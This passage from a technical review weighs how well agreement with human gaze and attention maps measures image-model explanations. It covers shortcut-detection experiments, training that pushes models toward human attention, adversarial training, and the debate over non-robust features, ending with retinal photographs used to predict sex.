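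The metric detected a shortcut that the researchers had planted. They added a small coloured square to images of handwritten digits and trained one model on data in which the colour revealed the digit. The model was 99.6 per cent accurate on similar images but only 46.1 per cent accurate when the colours were random. Its most important pixel lay on the digit in 4.8 per cent of cases, compared with 69.9 per cent for a model trained with random colours. The low score correctly indicated a problem without anyone having to guess that colour was the cause.

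In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model to recognize smiles using photographs in which people with black hair were usually smiling and people with blond hair usually were not. The model was 93.6 per cent accurate on test photographs with a similar bias and 66.2 per cent accurate on balanced ones. Its most important pixel was never in the mouth region, which again pointed to a real fault.

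However, Bang and colleagues also trained three models on balanced photographs, and all three reached 92 or 93 per cent accuracy. One had its most important pixel in the mouth region 84 per cent of the time. Another did so only 0.2 per cent of the time and mostly relied on the area around the nose. Judged by its use of the mouth, this model looks almost as bad as the one that had learned hair colour, although its training data offered no such shortcut and it was about as accurate as the others. Bang and colleagues therefore recommend checking several acceptable regions, but this helps only with valid features that people can list in advance.

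They also scored 195 models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Some accurate models had low alignment, and some well-aligned models were inaccurate. The scores depended heavily on the explanation method. The overlap measure ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM but only from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients. Alignment also did not predict how well a model's features transferred to a different image collection, though that collection had small, simple pictures, so this is weak evidence about harder cases. Still, a low alignment score seems more useful as a reason to investigate a model than as a basis for conclusions about it.

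### Human maps change with the task and the image

For gaze to serve as a fixed standard, the human map should not depend much on how researchers collect it. Müller and colleagues tested this by having 25 people sort 60 photographs into six categories: lighthouses and windmills (objects), offices and dining rooms (indoor scenes), and deserts and wheat fields (landscapes). The participants did this once while looking naturally, once while deliberately looking at the most relevant areas, and once with the added step of outlining the relevant area afterward.

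The researchers compared each human map with Grad-CAM heat maps for one image classifier. They kept the top 5 per cent of each map and measured how much of that area overlapped:

| How people produced the map | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Deliberate gaze | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawn outline | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Each column uses the same classifier, photographs and Grad-CAM maps, so only the human record can account for the differences in score. For objects, drawn outlines gave a higher score than either kind of gaze. For landscapes, all the scores were low, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

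The two human records also differed from each other. Natural gaze and drawn outlines overlapped by 0.57 for objects but only 0.17 for landscapes. It is hard to say which part of a desert image identifies it as a desert, and some participants outlined nearly all the sand while others picked a small patch. An explanation can hardly match both records when they overlap so little.

The large difference between objects and landscapes disappeared when Müller and colleagues instead used Pearson's correlation on the full maps. Drawn outlines scored between 0.52 and 0.55 for every type of image, and natural gaze scored between 0.24 and 0.31. The researchers think one measure captures where attention is strongest and the other captures how it spreads over the whole picture.

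Some of the disagreement between human gaze and Grad-CAM came from where people tend to look. They looked at boats near lighthouses, at anyone sitting in an office, and at the centre of landscapes even when nothing informative was there. People can also recognize the general type of a scene at a glance, before moving their eyes, so later fixations may have little to do with the decision. Other disagreements reflected faults in Grad-CAM or in the classifier. Grad-CAM tended to highlight the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill, while people looked more at the distinctive top, and it missed a lighthouse in the snow.

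A gaze score of 0.3 therefore has no fixed meaning. It could be good for a landscape and poor for a windmill, so researchers can only compare scores from the same images, task and measure. The experiment tested only Grad-CAM, so it does not show that the ranking of explanation methods would change. The two gaze tasks gave similar results, so small changes in the instructions may not matter much. Müller and colleagues add that researchers should not choose a way of collecting human maps for its high agreement, since that would make a test of agreement circular.

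### What recent gaze studies claim

Most recent work on language and vision-language models (which process both images and text) claims only that models resemble people. Tsipidi and colleagues ask what language models capture about human reading. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses attributions from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to predict where people look in a scene while they listen to speech. If the predictions are accurate, the attributions are useful for modelling people, whether or not they explain CLIP correctly.

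The boundary is less clear in work on text. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), a review, says many comparisons of model attention with gaze aim to improve explainability. It reports that patterns of agreement varied across studies that used different models, layers and gaze measures. *OASST-ETC Dataset* extends these comparisons to language model responses and also measures only similarity.

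*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compares the attention weights of four small captioning models with the gaze of 49 people on 200 photographs. Some participants described the whole scene, and others described what a person in it was paying attention to. The researchers wanted to know which parts of a model's design make its attention more humanlike. They make no claim about whether the attention weights faithfully explain the model's output.

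Their results show that a model can get a high gaze score even when its attention is almost uniform. The gaze of two people doing the same task had an average correlation of only about 0.25 to 0.27, which the researchers treated as the human ceiling. The models that generated text with an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 81 to 89 per cent of this ceiling. Yet they spread their attention over about 195 of the 196 patches in each picture, while human attention was equivalent to about 18 to 26 patches. Because Spearman's coefficient uses only ranks, tiny differences between patches were enough for a good score.

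In the scene description task, a map averaging people's fixations on all the *other* photographs reached 94 per cent of the ceiling, as high as any model tested. When the researchers controlled for where people tend to look regardless of the image, their own model with the highest raw score fell from 89 to 54 per cent of the ceiling. Molmo, a larger vision-language model, fell only from 94 to 89 per cent, so some of the agreement was specific to each image.

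Christian and colleagues also had to choose among many sets of attention weights in the Transformer models, and they reported the set that best matched human gaze. That choice is reasonable for finding out how humanlike a model's attention can be, but not for finding a faithful explanation.

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) scores the locations that vision-language models point to while reasoning about an image. It places a Gaussian bump around each location, adds a small uniform background, and asks how much more probable this map makes the human fixations than a uniform map does. If *f* is a fixation, *m* the model's map and *u* the uniform map, the score over *n* fixations is

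$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{m(f_i)}{u(f_i)}$$

This measure also penalizes features people don't look at. Suppose a model points to two places where people looked and two where they didn't, and the bumps of probability around these places don't overlap. Each bump then gets a quarter of the probability, instead of the half it would get if the model had pointed only to the first two. If the background is negligible, this lowers the score by log 2, or about 0.69. The paper reports gaze agreement separately from accuracy, and the score measures how well the model's locations match where people looked, not whether those locations caused the answer.

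Researchers who evaluate explanation methods directly also differ in what they claim. Ayyar and colleagues claim that their method is both faithful and plausible, but they test the two properties separately. They list agreement with gaze under plausibility, and deletion and insertion scores under correctness, so readers can see whether a method does well on one and badly on the other.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) blurs the distinction between explaining a model's decisions and matching human gaze. It starts from the need to characterize how models make decisions in high-risk uses, but then treats eye-tracking data as "ground truth" and describes agreement with it as the "fidelity" of saliency maps to human gaze. Its formula measures only the similarity between an attribution and a gaze map. The paper also applies different explanation methods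 to different types of network, such as Grad-CAM to convolutional networks and a version of LRP to vision transformers, so a difference in scores between network types could come from the networks or from the methods.

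## The proposal to train models to use the features people use

Some researchers accept the objection to gaze scores but propose to solve the problem by changing the model. If a model relied on the same features as people, a faithful explanation of it would also match gaze. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making models both robust and interpretable will require building human assumptions into their training. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) proposes training that brings a model's attributions closer to such assumptions, both for image classifiers and for agents that operate graphical interfaces.

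Changing only the explanation doesn't change which features the model relies on. In the film review example, the altered explanation omitted the exclamation mark, but the model still relied on it. Suppose the developer instead retrains the model until "Acting" contributes 0.25, "superb" 0.75 and the exclamation mark nothing. The altered explanation would then match the model exactly, and the cosine similarity between a faithful explanation and gaze would rise from 0.39 to 0.84.

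However, the new model is worse at classifying reviews like "Saw it tonight !". The old model labels such reviews "positive" because of the exclamation mark, which is usually correct. The new model has no features to add up in these reviews, so it labels them "negative".

### Adversarial training

Training normally adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its loss *L*, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Adversarial training adds a step. For each training image *x* with label *y*, the algorithm first searches for the small change δ that raises the loss most, usually by following the gradient for a few steps. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed image. The objective is

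$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

where Δ(*x*) is the set of permitted changes, such as those too small for a viewer to notice, and 𝔼 is the average over the data.

The label *y* is either +1 or −1, and *f*(*x*) is the value of a feature for input *x*. The feature is useful if *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after the worst permitted change to each input. Ordinary training rewards reliance on any useful feature. Adversarial training discourages reliance on non-robust features because the worst permitted change makes them indicate the wrong label, so relying on them raises the loss.

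Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect on gradients for a simple case. Two classes follow normal distributions with averages μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary. The gradient of the best classifier then points along Σ⁻¹μ. In other words, features that vary little get a large weight. Robust training leaves μ unchanged but replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

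where *I* is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the size of the permitted changes. The extra terms increase small variances the most in proportion, which reduces the weight on those features. The gradient turns towards μ, the direction that separates the two classes. More precisely, the researchers proved that the lowest possible cosine between the gradient and μ, over all choices of μ, is higher after robust training.

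An invented example with two features shows the gain and the cost. A coarse feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. A fine feature averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. The two are equally informative, but a change of 0.2 is enough to reverse the fine one. With 1/λ set to 0.1, the formulas give:

| | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
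| Cosine between gradient and class direction | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy on ordinary data | 92% | 86% |
| Accuracy if the fine feature stops predicting | 76% | 84% |
| Accuracy if something reverses the fine feature | 50% | 82% |

This cost isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar cases in which a classifier can be perfectly robust and perfectly accurate.

The mathematics involves no human observers, so the link to human perception comes from work on image networks. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with features that matter to people, such as edges. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which does not. They prove that the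 gradients of the best possible classifier lie on the signal, and their experiments suggest that robust training moves the gradients of real networks toward it. Too much robustness lowers accuracy and makes the gradients align less with human perception.

But the signal in this theory is whatever predicts the label, whether or not people look at it. If grass predicts cows, grass is part of the signal. Srinivas and colleagues also measured how closely gradients match human perception by comparing them with the gradients of a generative image model, not with data from people.

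Adversarial training therefore only partly fits the proposal. It discourages features that a tiny change can reverse, which are not the same as the features people overlook. A tiny change to an image cannot turn a pasture into a beach, so an adversarially trained network can still recognize cows by the grass.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, tested how far the effect extends beyond plain gradients. They applied nine attribution methods to 12 image networks and checked whether the maps fell on the object that people had boxed. Adversarially trained networks scored significantly better with the three gradient-based methods. Scores did not differ significantly with Grad-CAM and similar methods, or with methods that cover or blur parts of the image. If the robust networks had come to rely more on the object and less on the background,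 the other methods should have shown some of that change. More likely, the gradients became less noisy, although coarse maps could also miss a change in which details of the object a network uses.

### Training on human attention

The second route penalizes a model directly for relying on parts of the input that people do not consider important. The developer adds a loss term that grows with the distance between the model's attribution and a human map. Because the attribution depends on the model's parameters, training can adjust those parameters to bring the attribution closer to the map.

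The best-known version is the "neural harmonizer" of Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. Its human maps cover 196,499 ImageNet photographs and come from ClickMe, an online game in which players reveal the parts of a picture they think will help a neural network recognize the object. The maps therefore record what people judge important, as human rationales do, not where they looked.

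If *a* is the model's gradient map and *h* the human map, the harmonizer minimizes

$$\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|z(P_i(a))^{+}-z(P_i(h))^{+}\right\|_2+L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

Here *P<sub>i</sub>* produces smaller and blurrier copies of a map, so the comparison covers both broad regions and details. The function *z* rescales each copy to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets below-average values to zero. *L*<sub>task</sub> is the usual classification loss, and the last term discourages large parameters. Setting low values to zero focuses the comparison on the regions that stand out, but it also lets a model rely slightly on the background without a direct penalty.

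Fel and colleagues first measured how well 84 existing networks agreed with human maps. Each network's score was the Spearman correlation between its gradient map and the human map, divided by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of the human group. DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38 per cent. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8 per cent, scored 22 per cent, the same as a network with 63 per cent accuracy. Half of the networks scored no higher than the average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture.

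They then trained four networks with the harmonizer. A vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a grid of patches, went from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent agreement, and its accuracy improved by 4 per cent. Two others improved similarly, and the fourth gained agreement but hardly any accuracy. So the earlier trade-off between agreement and accuracy was avoidable, at least for these networks.

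The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers measured agreement with the same kind of gradient map that the penalty had trained. A matching map does not prove that the model has stopped using the old cue. For more independent evidence, Fel and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they showed 199 people pictures with only some of the most important pixels visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether there was an animal. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized ViT's accuracy rose in a more humanlike way than the ordinary ViT's, although nobody had trained it to do so. This shows that the harmonized network had learned to make better use of the regions people chose, but not how it would handle a misleading background.

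The decline in agreement among the most accurate networks is also open to interpretation. Fel and colleagues note that ImageNet's labels contain errors and that newer networks may partly owe their scores to shortcuts in the dataset. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same decline in a larger set of networks. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 agreed best with the ClickMe maps, accounting for about half of the variance, and agreement dropped steeply in more accurate networks. Some of the cues they describe, such as watermarks, are obvious shortcuts, but background textures and others could be valid wherever the same backgrounds accompany the same objects.

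### Experiments with gaze in 2026

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) fine-tuned only the attention layers of a ViT, about a third of its parameters, on maps from SALICON, which approximates fixations with mouse movements. Agreement with the human maps improved on all five measures, and more than in a control model trained on maps that belonged to other pictures. Accuracy did not change on ordinary, corrupted or unfamiliar photographs. The same procedure failed with a ResNet-50, a convolutional network without separate attention layers. Its correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent.

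The ViT result gives the proposal only limited support. Besides the attention penalty, the loss included a term that kept the image summary passed to the classifier close to the original model's. Two models that give the same output for every input depend on their inputs in the same way, even if their attention maps differ. To the extent that this term worked, the maps changed more than the reasons for the predictions did. Knights argues that the change was real, because the original model gave slightly more attention to large objects and the tuned one, like people, gave slightly more to small ones. However, this comparison also relies on attention maps.

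*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* used real eye tracking, with 7,109 trials of people reading charts, counting objects and searching pictures. A large model turned these recordings into written reasoning, with an image location for each step, and a smaller vision-language model learned to imitate the result. The experiment varied how closely the reasoning had to follow the fixations:

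| Reasoning used for training | Accuracy | Gaze agreement (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|---|
| Written without gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| A step for every fixation, taken from another trial | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| A selection of the fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 |
| Fixations as suggestions, with other places allowed | 65.3% | 0.84 |

The model with the highest gaze agreement was among the least accurate. Yet fixations from the wrong trial did equally little for accuracy, so the problem was probably the requirement to comment on every fixation, which led to repeated checking and loops. The last two rows are more relevant to non-human features. Allowing places nobody had fixated raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The paper suggests that people may not look directly at every region that could support the answer.

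Agreement and accuracy can also rise together. Further training that mainly rewarded correct answers, with no gaze data, raised the accuracy of both the first and last models in the table to 68.8 per cent and their gaze agreement to 0.99 and 1.15, respectively. In a task such as reading a value off a chart, the evidence is in a few specific places that both a person and a model have to find.

In robotics, the effect of the penalty has depended heavily on its strength. For *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of people operating a robot remotely and penalized the robot's control model when its attention differed from theirs. Average success on 18 tasks rose from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent. On the six tasks used to compare penalties, success was 59.5 per cent without a penalty, 73.5 per cent with a weight of 0.001, 58.0 per cent with 0.01 and 38.0 per cent with 10. A map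 that always favoured the centre of the picture gave only 55.5 per cent, so the gain from the weak penalty depended on where people looked. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that similar training raised the share of human gaze on the ten patches the model attended to most from 19 to 51 per cent. These studies measure attention and success, and do not establish that attention explains the robot's actions.

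### Robust models and faithful explanations

Even if a model becomes more humanlike, its explanations may still be unfaithful. Earlier work had found that the attributions of robust models look more plausible, and Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, examined whether these attributions are also more faithful. They compared a standard network with two robust ones, one trained on images with random noise and the other a Bayesian network, which treats its parameters as uncertain quantities. Neither robust network had undergone adversarial training.

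Nielsen and colleagues avoided deleting pixels. Their test adds a faint copy of the attribution *a* to the image, again and again:

$$x_{s+1}=x_s+\varepsilon a,\qquad \varepsilon=0.1$$

If the attribution is large where the model is sensitive, accuracy should fall quickly. The test compared the fall in accuracy for each of six attribution methods with the effect of random noise, using one set of everyday photographs and three sets of medical images.

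Robust models did not have more faithful attributions overall, doing better with some methods and worse with others. The Bayesian network had the best results with plain gradients, which were the most faithful methods in the test along with a smoothed version. Gradients ranked highly partly because of the test's design, since a gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change has the most effect. A model can also depend on an object without being sensitive to faint changes in it, which is what the test measures. The study is therefore moderate evidence that robust training makes attributions look better without reliably making them more accurate.

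### The cost in accuracy

In the tests by Nourelahi and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.2 to 56.3 per cent, and that of a DenseNet-161 from 77.1 to 66.1 per cent. AdvProp, which trains on both ordinary and altered images, avoided the loss and reached 77.3 per cent with a ResNet-50. However, the AdvProp networks' gradient maps were noisier than those of the network trained only on altered images.

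The effect on accuracy also depends on the data. The noise-trained network of Nielsen and colleagues scored 70 per cent on everyday photographs, against 84 per cent for the standard one. On the three medical collections, it matched the standard network or did one point better. The models trained by Fel and colleagues became more accurate. Human maps can give a model information that its labels lack, such as which of several objects in a photograph the label refers to.

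When training makes a classifier perform worse, the loss is worth accepting if the features that training removes are likely to fail in use. In the two-feature example, the robust classifier is 6 points worse while the fine feature works and 8 points better when that feature stops being predictive. It performs better overall only if the feature fails in more than about 43 per cent of cases. If something reverses the feature instead, as an attacker might, the threshold is about 16 per cent.

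The case for retraining is clearest when the shortcuts are planted. *Learning to Look* (2025) trained networks to attend to the digit in images where colour or a decoy patch also revealed the answer. The reference maps came from another model, not from people. The method achieved the best reported results on the coloured digits and competitive results on the decoys. A network gains nothing useful by relying on the colour, because the colour will not predict the digit anywhere else. Researchers who want a model of human vision also have a reason to accept lower accuracy, since a more accurate network is less useful to them if it works differently from human vision.

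The case for this training is much weaker when the feature people overlook is valid and conditions are stable. Experiments on image classifiers indicate that non-robust features can be predictive on new photographs. Linsley and colleagues, who want more humanlike models for vision science, accept that non-human strategies may be highly valuable in biomedical image analysis. The developer of a diagnostic model could test the original and retrained versions on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. If the original is still more accurate there, retraining has probably removed valid features, and patients would get more wrong diagnoses even though the explanations look familiar to their doctors.

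## Whether image models rely correctly on features people cannot see

The objection to gaze scores rests on the premise that a model can reach correct answers using features in places where people do not look. For image models, the best-known evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, usually too little for a viewer to notice, so that a model gives the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these alterations can reverse patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label on ordinary photographs. Many researchers had instead seen adversarial examples as flaws that better models would not have.

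### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The previous section described useful and robustly useful features in words. Formally, a feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, such as how furry the animal looks, on a scale where its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With a label *y* of +1 or −1, the feature is useful if, for some positive number ρ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

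It is robustly useful if, for some positive number γ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

Here "inf" is the lowest value that any permitted change δ can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second even when γ is zero.

In the two-feature example from the previous section, the coarse and fine features both have an average *y*·*f*(*x*) of 0.71 on the new scale. A change of 0.2 in the wrong direction lowers the coarse feature's average to 0.57 and the fine feature's to −0.71, so the fine feature now predicts the wrong class.

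### Training on photographs that look mislabelled

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features could help:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. They chose a target class for each photograph. In one version the target was random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so that every bird got the target "cat".
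3. They changed each photograph in 100 small steps to make the classifier answer with the target class, while keeping the total change below a limit.
4. They replaced the correct label with the target.
5. They trained a new classifier on the altered photographs and tested it on untouched photographs with correct labels.

In symbols, step 3 looks for

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L_C(x',t)$$

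where *L<sub>C</sub>* is the first classifier's loss, *t* the target and ε the limit. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the limit was 0.5. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so a change of this size, spread evenly, alters each value by about 0.009. A viewer sees a normal photograph of a bird with the label "cat".

Anyone who learned from what is visible in these pictures would fail the test. With random targets, the visible content carries almost no information about the label. With fixed targets, it is actively misleading, because a classifier that learned the visible shapes would go on to call real birds cats. The new classifiers nevertheless did well on untouched photographs:

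| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is harder to judge because its nine classes of animal photographs differ greatly in size. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original categories, so always answering "dog" could score around 58 per cent. Training on the altered data did not favour that answer, because random targets made every label equally common and fixed targets gave the dog photographs a different label.

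Ilyas and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 classifier from the fixed-target version against the shifted labels, where "cat" counts as the right answer for a bird. Its answers matched the shifted labels 16.2 per cent of the time and the true labels 43.7 per cent of the time. The invisible patterns had therefore influenced it more than the visible shapes, although both predicted the labels in its training data. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network in step 1, the result reversed, and the new classifier matched the shifted labels 65.5 per cent of the time and the true labels 5.8 per cent of the time.

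On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected separately, the classifiers scored 55 per cent after training with random targets and 44 per cent after training with fixed targets. The patterns therefore count as valid features, at least for photographs of this kind.

### Whether visible features leaked in

The small changes in step 3 could contain faint traces of visible features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a permitted change can shift it by 0.1. With random targets, half of the photographs labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature would average 0 without the changes. The changes raise the average to 0.1 in photographs labelled "cat" and lower it to −0.1 in those labelled "dog". A new classifier could learn from this difference and then do well on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, where the difference is ten times larger.

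Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10. He trained a simple linear classifier on the altered photographs, using only ten features he could prove were robust. With random targets, it classified 23.5 per cent of the untouched photographs correctly. This is a minimum, because more complex robust features could leak more. Goh compares it with a total of 88 per cent, but that appears to be the restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3 per cent. Leakage may therefore explain more of the random-target result than his comparison suggests.

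With fixed targets, Goh's classifier scored 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The cat and dog example shows why. If the targets swap the two classes, every photograph labelled "cat" shows a dog, and the feature averages −0.9 in these photographs even after the push, so it still indicates a dog. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in their replies to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that they designed the fixed-target version partly to rule out leakage. The 43.7 per cent is therefore better evidence than the higher scores with random targets.

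### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a tiny change can fool a network without adding any pattern that predicts the target class. His method changes a photograph so that one network answers with the target, while ten other networks, trained separately for the same task, keep giving the correct answer. In each step it lowers the sum

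$$L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i,x,y)\right]$$

where *f* is the network under attack, the *f<sub>i</sub>* are the other ten, *t* is the target and *y* the true class. This removes changes that would persuade networks in general.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of change:

| Limit on the change | Method | Fools a newly trained network | New classifier, true labels | New classifier, shifted labels |
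|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value | Standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Largest change to any value | Nakkiran | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Overall size | Standard | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Overall size | Nakkiran | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's changes fooled the original network at least 98.6 per cent of the time but almost never fooled a new one. A classifier trained on images with these changes learned the visible shapes and labelled birds as cats. A classifier trained on images with the standard changes did learn something that worked on untouched photographs. However, with a limit on the largest change to any value, it relied more on visible shapes than on invisible patterns, while Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite with their settings. Whether a classifier relies more on shapes or patterns evidently depends on how the researcher makes the changes.

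Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern to find. A network had to distinguish black images from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10 per cent of the images. A simple linear classifier could do this even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9. A deep network was robust after one pass through the training data, but after it was trained until it had memorized nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its answer for almost every test image.

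A network can be sensitive to image changes that do not help predict the label. A gradient map that disagrees with gaze may therefore accurately show this kind of sensitivity rather than a valid feature.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples come from faults of this kind, but they claim that others come from useful features, so fixing the faults will not remove the problem. They add that Nakkiran's result supports a link they had already proposed, in which changes also fool other networks if they carry useful features but not otherwise.

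Nakkiran considers the formal definition empty because any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all real data. Goh (2019) also points out, in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, that adding a fragile, useless signal to a robust feature such as body shape can produce a combination that meets the definition, although only the visible part is predictive. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such combinations can meet the definition, but say that they could not explain the results of the fixed-target experiment. An attack on such a combination would reverse only the useless signal, so the new classifier would learn to associate a bird's body with the label "cat" and would fail on real photographs. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition does.

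### Transfer to other training methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a useful feature should help a network however the network is trained. They used another method of making training pictures from the same work by Ilyas and colleagues. The method alters an unrelated photograph, say of a truck, until the last internal layer of an ordinary network responds to it much as it does to a particular photograph of a bird. The altered picture still looks more like the truck but is labelled "bird". Ilyas and colleagues had found that a classifier trained on such pictures was 87.7 per cent accurate on unaltered photographs. When the method uses an adversarially trained network instead, it produces pictures that contain mainly robust features.

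Li and colleagues trained networks on both sets of pictures with four methods. One was ordinary training with labels. The others were contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of a picture, masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned, and calculated

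$$\text{relative usefulness}=\frac{\text{accuracy after training on the constructed pictures}}{\text{accuracy after training on ordinary pictures}}$$

On CIFAR-10, the lowest value across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Similarly, adversarial examples often fooled networks with a different architecture, but rarely networks that had learned by a different method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method. They compare these features to a backdoor pattern, a meaningless mark that someone plants in the training data to trigger a particular answer.

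This is good evidence that non-robust features do not describe images in a generally useful way, but weaker evidence that they are invalid for classification. Unlike a planted mark, the non-robust features predicted the labels of unaltered photographs. A pattern that separates birds from cats, or a subtle sign of disease in a scan, may be useless for filling in a hidden patch of the image. Li and colleagues changed the training method but not the conditions in which the classifier works, so they did not test whether the features are shortcuts in the usual sense. They also did not repeat the experiment with relabelled photographs.

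Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on pictures with robust features produces a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues also tested such networks with a stronger attack, and the networks classified less than 20 per cent of the altered photographs correctly. The procedure for making these pictures evidently does not cleanly separate what people can see in a photograph from what they cannot.

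### How much ordinary networks depend on these features

The fixed-target result holds despite the criticism. Photographs contain patterns that people cannot see but networks can learn, and these patterns predict the correct label on new photographs. Engstrom and colleagues also point to an experiment in which networks learned to classify images from only their finest detail, which looks meaningless to people.

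It is harder to say how much an ordinary network relies on such patterns, because the altered training data made everything else useless or misleading. Two figures from Ilyas and colleagues give a rough idea. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3 to 90.8 per cent, so a network can achieve most of the accuracy without non-robust features. Yet changes within the 0.5 limit could make the ordinary network misclassify every test photograph. Fragile patterns can clearly influence its decisions more than everything a person would see, although some of this fragility may be of the kind Nakkiran describes.

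None of these experiments recorded gaze. The researchers could change any pixel, and they did not report whether the useful patterns lay on the animals or in the background. They therefore showed that valid features can be invisible to people, but not that these features lie in places people don't look.

### Sex from retinal photographs

Medical images allow a more direct comparison with experts if the correct answer does not depend on how an expert reads the image. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. The labels came from patients' records, and retina specialists cannot readily do the task themselves.

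The network was trained on 173,819 photographs of 84,743 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. On later photographs from the same study, it was 86.5 per cent accurate. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random woman's photograph as more likely to be female than a random man's, was 0.93, where guessing gives 0.5. An earlier network by Poplin and colleagues, trained on almost 1.8 million photographs, reached 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated that result. Korot and colleagues came close with a different system, though part of the data came from the same source.

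They also tested the network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, taken with a different camera. Accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent overall, with 85.4 per cent for eyes without disease in the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, and 69.4 per cent for eyes with such disease. The cue is therefore valid for healthy eyes in a second setting, so a quirk of one camera is unlikely to explain it, but it is less reliable where disease has damaged the fovea. The network was also 77 per cent accurate on UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess.

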